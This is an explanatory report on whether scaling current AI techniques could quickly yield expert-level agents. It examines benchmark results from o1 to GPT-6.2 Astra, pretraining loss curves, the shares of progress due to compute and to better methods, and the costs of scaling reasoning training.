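# Can scaling current AI techniques quickly produce agents at the level of top human experts, and how much disruption could follow?

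## What is being claimed, and which techniques does it rest on?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text and code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have improved them largely by scaling, which means using a known method with more computing power, more data, larger models or more thinking time. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. Since late 2024, many observers have argued that further scaling will soon produce agents as capable as the best human experts. A stronger version of the claim adds that such agents will speed up AI research itself, and therefore the disruption AI causes elsewhere.

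### From o1 to o3

Two OpenAI models set off the argument. On 12 September 2024 the company presented o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On that year's AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Two charts in the same announcement probably mattered more than the scores. They showed o1's accuracy rising smoothly with the computing power used to train it and with the computing power it used while working on a question. The horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computing power rather than adding a fixed amount.

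Then, on 20 December, OpenAI showed o3 and reported that it had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians. Earlier models had solved about 2%. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation Epoch AI's page on the test.

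The other came from ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for most people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o scored 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, checked o3's performance itself. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times the computing power. ARC Prize puts the cost at $26 a puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, against roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize still called the result a breakthrough, but added that o3 failed some very easy puzzles and was not yet artificial general intelligence (AGI).

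OpenAI announced o3 too late for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, which had been written by 5 December. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note before publication in January. He wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests, and that the ARC-AGI result had seemed out of reach until recently. He took the results as evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". He also wrote that we need to understand how developers' own use of AI might affect the speed of AI development. The note contains nearly the whole claim in cautious form, along with the main reservation, which is that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information about how o3 did on open-ended, real-world tasks.

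The version of o3 released to customers scored lower than the one OpenAI presented in December. *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* (BusinessGhana) recounts that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the December FrontierMath figure to "aggressive test-time compute settings". When Epoch AI tested the released version, it scored around 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates that test to 18 April 2025. There was also a conflict of interest. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to the solutions, except those for a 50-problem holdout set. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% or 53% on ARC-AGI, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, and under 3% on a harder second edition. OpenAI confirmed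 that this was a different model from the December one and used less computing power per question. These findings don't make the December results false, but those results showed what a very expensive run could reach, not what customers could buy the following spring.

These 2024 scores are all out of date, and the old FrontierMath percentages are not directly comparable with new ones because Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. At the end of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's ranking of models. The earlier GPT-6 Astra has scored as high as 99.9% on the third edition of the ARC puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met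 Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

### How developers make an agent

Developers begin with pretraining. They collect a very large body of text and code and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

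Developers measure the outcome as loss, or log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting text kept out of training. Lower is better. If a model always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance, its loss would be the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. Loss is only an indirect measure of usefulness. A freshly pretrained model continues text, and it needs further training on example answers and human preferences before it reliably does what a user asks.

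Reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, comes after that. The developer picks problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code with tests. The model writes many step-by-step attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning in the attempts that pass the check more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. OpenAI (2025) reports increasing both the training compute and the amount of thinking by another factor of ten for o3.

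This method depends on a checker, which limits where it works. A program can tell in a second whether code passes its tests, but no program can tell, at least not easily, whether a research question was worth asking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly finds the clearest progress in mathematics, logic puzzles and structured scientific questions, where a person or program can verify the steps.

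After training, developers and users can still improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, the computing power used when the model runs. The model can work through a longer chain of thought or make many attempts at a problem in parallel. On one exam, o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a second trained program chose among 1,000 attempts. The model's weights were the same throughout. The drawback is that the user pays for the extra compute on every question, whereas the developer pays for training once.

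Ordinary software around a reasoning model, usually called scaffolding or a harness, turns it into an agent. The model writes a request, such as to run a program or open a web page. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Developers now train models directly for this. OpenAI, for example, used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use a tool as well as how.

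The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the third edition of ARC-AGI, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. At the same reasoning effort setting, the model scored 54.8% with a harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves and compressed long histories. A statement about what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the software and budget used.

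### Putting the claim in measurable terms

The phrase "as good as top experts" is clear only when it comes with a comparison group and a task. From here on, a top-percentile expert is a person in roughly the top one percent of a named group of specialists on a named task. With its 1,000 attempts, o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States on the AIME. That is a very high rank among school students, but it is little evidence of how o1 compares with research mathematicians. o1 also beat experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI, on a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI warned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", and beating a sample of PhDs on an exam does not put a model in the top percentile of scientists.

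Some popular definitions of AGI require less skill but more breadth. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tks a person can do with a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. Meeting this definition doesn't require matching the top percentile in any field, and a model that does so in only one field could still fall far short.

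The useful measure for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long human experts need. An agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. Its horizon at 80% will normally be shorter, so a horizon means very little without its success rate. An employer deciding whether to leave an agent alone for a week would presumably want a success rate well above 50%.

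Acceleration is the most easily misunderstood of the three terms. Research acceleration means how many times faster AI capabilities improve because AI systems do part of the research. At a factor of two, progress that would have taken two years without their help takes one. The term excludes speedups from other causes, such as companies buying more chips. It also differs from how much faster a researcher does a single task. Writing code twice as fast shortens a project by much less than half if most of the time goes on waiting for experiments.

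Any such factor requires a measure of capabilities, usually a capability index, which statistically combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI publishes one (the ECI) and Anthropic has its own (the AECI). Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. The single score therefore hides differences as large as the gaps between rival models. Scores also change over time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 an ECI of 166 rather than 164. An index like this is better for tracking trends over years than for determining which model is ahead in a given month.

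### Four links that can each fail

With these terms in place, the claim comes apart into four statements:

1. Scaling keeps paying: more training, more reasoning training and more inference compute go on producing gains worth their cost.
2. The gains reach the level of top-percentile experts, including on tasks without an automatic checker.
3. Skill on tests carries over to long independent work.
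4. Agents with that skill speed up AI research and bring rapid change outside it.

Someone could think each of these four statements is likely and still doubt that all four are true. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be about 41%. The statements also depend on each other less than the list suggests. Agents well below the top percentile could speed up research by doing its routine parts, so the last statement might come partly true without the second.

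Whether scaling will keep producing gains depends a good deal on what counts as a current technique. ARC Prize concluded that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced o3's results, and that further progress would come from new ideas. OpenAI described o3 as following the same scaling path as before, this time in reinforcement learning. Both seem right, but about different steps. Moving from GPT-4o to o1 took a new kind of training, while moving from o1 to o3, on OpenAI's account, mostly took more of it. The claim that scaling will keep working cannot be proved wrong if every future invention counts as scaling, but limiting it to the methods of 2024 makes it a claim about something no laboratory is doing.

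The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models' abilities as "jagged" because models excel on some hard tests but do poorly on some basic tasks. Better average performance therefore does not guarantee expert-level work, since the weakest skill a job needs may not improve with the average.

Current evidence gives the claim least support at the step from tests to long independent work. The same survey describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do worse in real conditions than their test scores suggest. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons for this gap: benchmark designers often calibrate tests against earlier AI systems instead of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to the test. In the paper's trial, which covered work such as graphic design and planning research projects, Claude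 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available marks. The trial was small, and Mantell and Stewart count 11 tasks, all from one employer. Scoring 65% of the marks also doesn't mean finishing 65% of the jobs, since a report missing a third of its requirements may be useless.

AI research could easily accelerate without the rest of the economy doing the same. The research happens largely on computers, inside companies that want to automate it and can do so without anyone's permission. Hospitals and courts face other constraints that a better model does not remove. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its list of benchmark successes, so fast progress inside the laboratories would not by itself determine how quickly everyone else is affected.

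## How much progress comes from more computing power, and how much from better methods?

A developer can improve a model by spending more computing power on a known method, or by finding a method that produces a better model with the same computing power. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell which happened. Pretraining loss is useful for telling them apart, because researchers have a formula that relates it to computing power. AI companies rarely share their loss figures, but OpenAI published its own on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did the same on 4 December.

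### The scaling law

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss. The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in the test set, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% (as a geometric mean). At a loss of 0.76, the typical probability is 47%.

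Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem, because the better a model predicts what comes next, the fewer bits it takes to record it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. A model with a loss of 0.99 uses about 1.43 bits per token and one with a loss of 0.76 uses about 1.10, so the second could store the same text in 23% less space.

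In 2020 Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues reported that loss falls with training compute along a power law. A common form of the law is:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the scaling law L = E + A/C^α, L is the loss and C is the training compute, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). E is a floor set by the unpredictability in text that no model can remove. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from many smaller training runs. Results that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 imply an α of about 0.15, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute then removes about 29% of the gap between the loss and the floor. A gap of 0.40 would shrink to 0.28, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 0.20. Under this law more compute always lowers the loss, but each tenfold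 increase lowers it by less than the one before.

Better methods act as a multiplier on compute, C, in the formula. If cleaner data lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the compute, the compute multiplier is 3 and C becomes 3C. This product of actual compute and algorithmic efficiency is called effective compute. Tripling compute has the same effect on loss as tripling efficiency, so nobody can separate the two from loss figures alone.

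### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki released results for 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (lower is better), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The loss then hardly changed for almost three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI has now trained models with losses below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce what the company calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

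Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two connected straight lines to the points. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year along the first line and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, along the second, which begins in February 2026. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit, so that model does not drive the result.

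The slower rate, 0.022 a year, is an average over two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the average rate, and then fell almost no further until 2026. Counting only from GPT-4, the rate in 2026 is more than seven times the earlier rate. But the step to GPT-4 shows that loss has fallen rapidly before.

The recent fall in loss is also hard to convert into effective compute. At METR's faster rate, loss would drop from 0.90 to about 0.78 in nine months. If α is 0.15 and the floor for this kind of code is 0.3, that drop requires about 4.4 times the effective compute. It requires about 11 times with a floor of 0.5, and about 450 times with a floor of 0.7. These floors are invented for illustration, but they show that a small change in loss can represent a modest or an enormous advance, depending on the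 floor.

The test set consists of code from one company, and OpenAI admits that the amount is small. Progress in predicting that code may not match progress in predicting medical notes or legal arguments. Raschka mentions that developers decide during pretraining work how much code to put in the training data. Raising that share would probably reduce the loss on a code test more than it improved the model's general ability.

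Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, relays a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so GPT-4o may have been better relative to GPT-4 than the curve suggests. That could explain part of the flat stretch, but not by itself a steep fall two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more generally that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

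If the break is real, the simplest explanation may be that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That date is close to the break METR found. gw suggests that OpenAI applied these saved-up improvements together, then scaled up several times in quick succession using computing power that had been available for some time. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave enough time for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

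Alternatively, OpenAI's researchers may now be finding improvements faster than before, perhaps partly because AI helps them. If the company has instead been catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the saved improvements, whereas faster research should keep it falling quickly. Nine months of data from one company are too few to tell which explanation is right. Neither explanation shows how much of the fall came from compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would be needed to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

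### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Loss falls over time on both companies' charts. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

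Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives figures from his article that show how much this matters. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
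|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal to the other Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal to the other Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal to the other Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the AECI, although their losses differ by only 0.002. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, letting a model write out a chain of thought does not lower its measured loss either, so the loss curve also leaves out the benefit of longer thinking. Judged only by the loss figures available in 2025, o3 would have seemed hardly better than GPT-4o and clearly worse than GPT-4.5, but it scored well above both on the AECI.

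GPT-4.5 did not have the reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, so the table does not show that pretraining had stopped mattering. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher. Lower loss came with higher ability in that comparison too. A comparison of two models is weak evidence, though, since OpenAI may have changed other parts of their training as well.

Developers can also shift the loss figure without improving the model much, by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation. oaoage lists this among Kaplan's objections. This matters most for anyone who wants to use loss to limit training, but it also makes loss a less neutral record of progress.

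### Why pretraining seemed to have stalled

Many people in 2024 and 2025 believed that pretraining had reached its limits, and the new figures show why. OpenAI was the best-known developer, and its base models (models before reasoning training) barely improved on its own test for almost three years. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

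GPT-4.5 probably did more than any other model to spread the belief that scaling had stalled. OpenAI released it in February 2025, between o1 and o3. It was large and expensive to run, and it scored lower on many tests than a smaller model with reasoning training. But its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, which is more than a year's progress at METR's slower rate, and its index score was higher. GPT-4.5 therefore doesn't support the claim that loss had stopped falling as models grew, or the separate claim that lower loss no longer made models more capable. Talk of a stall mixed up the two. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because reasoning training had just produced gains of 15 to 22 points on models whose loss had barely changed.

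Companies therefore had good reason to spend their next dollar on reasoning training. Raschka recalls that it got most of the attention and that pretraining was "boring", though in his view pretraining had not plateaued. A larger base model also costs more to run every time a customer uses it, so a moderate gain from pretraining is harder to justify commercially.

The 2026 figures are strong evidence against a ceiling at the level of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5. OpenAI's later base models had much lower prediction error than either, and they were still trained by next-token prediction on a very large body of data. But the sceptics had noticed a real slowdown. A leading, well-funded company went almost three years without much improvement in its base models, and if gw is right, this was because it tried to scale up and failed. The scaling law describes what happens when a larger training run works, but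 it doesn't guarantee that engineers can make the run work or that the company will think it worth paying for.

### The compute behind the Claude models

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that many used considerably fewer. Public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning.

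Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so a model at Kaplan's threshold has had only about five times as much. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a leading model of mid-2026 would have used nearly 2 × 10^27 operations, about eighteen times the threshold. Most Claude models are far better than GPT-4, so most of that improvement must have come from something other than larger training runs.

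Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of AI models, recalls guessing that Anthropic had initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations, an example of how far off outsiders were. After the disclosure, Nesov suggested that these models might have about 450 billion active parameters (the weights used for any one token) and 60 training tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens in all. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total would be about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below Kaplan's threshold.

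"Most" leaves room for important exceptions. Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more, and thinks the same is probably true of Opus 5.5. The strongest models may therefore still depend on very large training runs. Developers can also train a smaller model partly on a larger one's output, in which case the operations counted for the smaller model could leave out much of the compute that made it good.

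Outsiders can confirm only part of Kaplan's account. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026 and found that the company's models were improving faster than before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, which agrees with Kaplan. But *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that METR could not publish Anthropic's own assessment of its fundamental algorithmic progress, which would be the most useful figure to compare with Kaplan's claim.

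### Dividing the credit

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, a round number near the long-run trend for leading models. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Together, these gains would increase effective compute 24-fold a year. Because the two factors multiply, we can use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the growth. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39 and that of 6 is 1.79, for a total of 3.18, so efficiency would account for 56% of the growth and compute for 44%.

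I would not read much into the exact percentages, one might say, but even the inputs are shaky for 2026.

In the 2025 forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a commenter forecast that training compute would keep growing on trend until 2026, when AI companies would complete their first one-gigawatt data-centre campuses. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a company won't necessarily use all its chips for a single training run. It can use the extra capacity for experiments or for serving customers instead. If the compute in a typical training run only doubled each year, efficiency's share would rise from 56% to 72%.

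The efficiency figure is even less certain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested it by taking a publicly available training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, training small models on different combinations, and comparing the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training procedures had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far below sixfold.

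Several differences could explain the gap between the two rates. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's threshold, and some improvements may help only in large models. They also studied public methods, while the leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and they left out reinforcement learning. An estimate based on the benchmark scores of finished models can also include gains from later training. So the two rates partly measure different things, and neither directly measures what the leading companies achieved in 2026. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods gave about a threefold gain in effective compute that year.

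Choosing training text more carefully is one example of a better method, and it produced much of the gain that Patel and Han found. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 datasets started from copies of the whole web, and their creators trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han caution that such filtering may help large models less, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text and because strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same data many times.

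They also argue that the 3.7-fold figure undervalues research on the models themselves. Large training runs tend to break down because the updates to the weights can grow uncontrollably or shrink to almost nothing, or the chips can run out of memory. Many of the most important inventions made it possible to use more compute by solving such problems. The resulting gains count as compute in the calculation above, although they would have been impossible without the better methods.

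Better methods also depend on computing power, because researchers find them by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments with the same labour would speed up progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but they illustrate how Kaplan can credit algorithms with most of the progress and still call compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

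### What this does to the word "scaling"

Strictly speaking, scaling excludes new methods. If every developer froze its methods today and training compute kept growing fourfold a year, effective compute would take about 2.3 years to grow 24-fold, instead of one year. That is less than half the assumed pace, and the slowdown could be greater if Kaplan's account of recent years is right. So people who expect expert-level agents soon because of past trends are usually also counting on better methods, whether or not they mention it.

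A looser meaning of "current techniques" includes the steady improvements to data, model design and training procedures. This is closer to what the companies do, and it seems a fair reading as long as the basic recipe of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning stays the same. But it makes the forecast less secure, because the power law lets a developer estimate what ten times the compute will do before paying for it, while no similarly reliable law predicts how soon researchers will find the next threefold gain in efficiency. Patel and Han describe one way the gains could stall. Developers can filter a fixed supply of human text only so many times, and the two did not test how well text written by models can replace it. They have no particular reason to expect a stall, but if data has driven most of the efficiency gains so far, how long the trend can last depends heavily on how well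 model-written text works as a replacement.

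## How far can reasoning training and longer thinking be scaled?

Reasoning training depends less on human text than pretraining does, because the model writes most of its own training material. It requires a supply of problems, a way to check the answers and a great deal of computing power. It also makes models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every answer.

### One round of training

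AI companies publish little about how they train their best models, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure in detail. In each round, the model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 attempts at each, or 768 in all. An attempt can contain about 12,000 tokens of thinking and another 2,000 for the solution. The training system then rewards each attempt based on whether its answer is right.

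The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt scored 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Researchers call this difference the advantage. The procedure adjusts the model's weights to make every token in the four correct attempts slightly more probable and every token in the twelve failures slightly less probable. It limits how much any one attempt can change the model, because large changes tend to make training unstable. The updated model then attempts new problems.

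If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. As the model improves, it solves more of the old problems on every attempt, so the developer has to find harder ones that the model can sometimes solve and that a program can still check.

The feedback is also crude. Pretraining provides a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may provide one right-or-wrong signal for 10,000 tokens of work. A pointless detour in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Most of the computing power goes to generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, the same number of operations costs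 twice as much in reinforcement learning.

### Solved problems as training data

In January 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that the main purpose of a model like o1 might be to produce training data for the next model, rather than to serve customers. The developer can take the model's solution to each problem, remove the dead ends, and train the next model on the result. The new model then quickly finds answers that took the old one a long search. It can spend its own thinking time on harder problems, and its solutions become training data for the model after that. Gwern compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which learned from its own games and eventually played well even with very little search. If this works for language models, high inference costs are partly temporary, because a company can pay for an expensive search once and train the result into a cheaper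 model.

Gwern cautioned that until "real far transfer" appeared (gains on tasks quite unlike the training problems), this kind of training might be a trick that raised benchmark scores once before progress returned to normal.

Epoch AI notes that Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron model partly on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and that Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning then took less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. Both developers were copying skills from an existing model, so these cases are good evidence that training on solved problems can pass on an ability with little compute, but much weaker evidence that a model can use its own solutions to get far beyond where it started.

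### How long could the cheap phase last?

OpenAI increased the compute for reasoning training tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. At that pace, the compute would grow a thousandfold in a year. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long this could continue, using DeepSeek-R1 as a guide because OpenAI had not disclosed absolute figures. R1 scored about as well as o1, and its reasoning training took roughly 6 × 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million, or about 20% of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining. That share is uncertain, since Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75%, counted in chip-hours, for the closely related R1-Zero.

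The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations in total. Reasoning training would have to grow about 170-fold from R1's level to reach 10^26, which would take nine months at the pace from o1 to o3. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run short of suitable problems, and that nobody knew how well the gains would carry over to subjects less tidy than mathematics and coding. But better data and methods might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

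Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) makes a more pessimistic case. In one chart that OpenAI published alongside o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, and Ord found a similar slope for several other models and tests. In a second chart, 100 times more reasoning training raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. That slope is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times more training. A later OpenAI chart shows a roughly similar trend, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ten times more reasoning training therefore raises scores about as much as three times more inference compute.

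Reasoning training and longer thinking are also linked. Reasoning training somewhat improves a model's answers of the same length, but in Ord's analysis the model gains much more from being able to make good use of longer answers, about 30 times longer in one example. Getting most of the benefit therefore costs more for every question.

Despite this, developers could at first scale up reasoning training with little effect on total training compute, because they started from almost nothing. Ord supposes that o1's reasoning training used 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Using ten times as much for o3 would then have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. But in July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's reasoning training as for its pretraining. From that point,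 another tenfold increase in reasoning training would raise the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. Each tenfold increase after that would multiply the total by nearly ten.

Ord then estimated what it would take to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which came from about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that the same improvement takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reasoning training needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would have to increase a millionfold. Ord calculated that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five whole data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. He also thought pretraining had stalled, leaving longer thinking as the main way to turn more compute into better results.

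The figure of a million is the least certain part of the argument. It comes from combining rough measurements of different things and squaring the result, which magnifies any error. If 100 times more pretraining were equivalent to 300 times more inference instead of 1,000, the figure would be 90,000. The 5.5-fold increase is much more certain because it follows from arithmetic once the two kinds of training use the same amount of compute.

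### Replies to Ord

One reader of the forum version, *How well does RL scale?* (2025), objected that an older model's score eventually stops rising however long it thinks, and that more reasoning training raises that limit. GPT-5 with a large thinking budget can do things that GPT-4 could not do with any budget. Epoch AI made a similar point in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. Ord agreed that the training makes longer thinking useful, but answered that users still have to pay for the thinking. He also conceded that a sentence about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence came across more strongly than he meant. His main claim was that growth in compute would help less than it used to.

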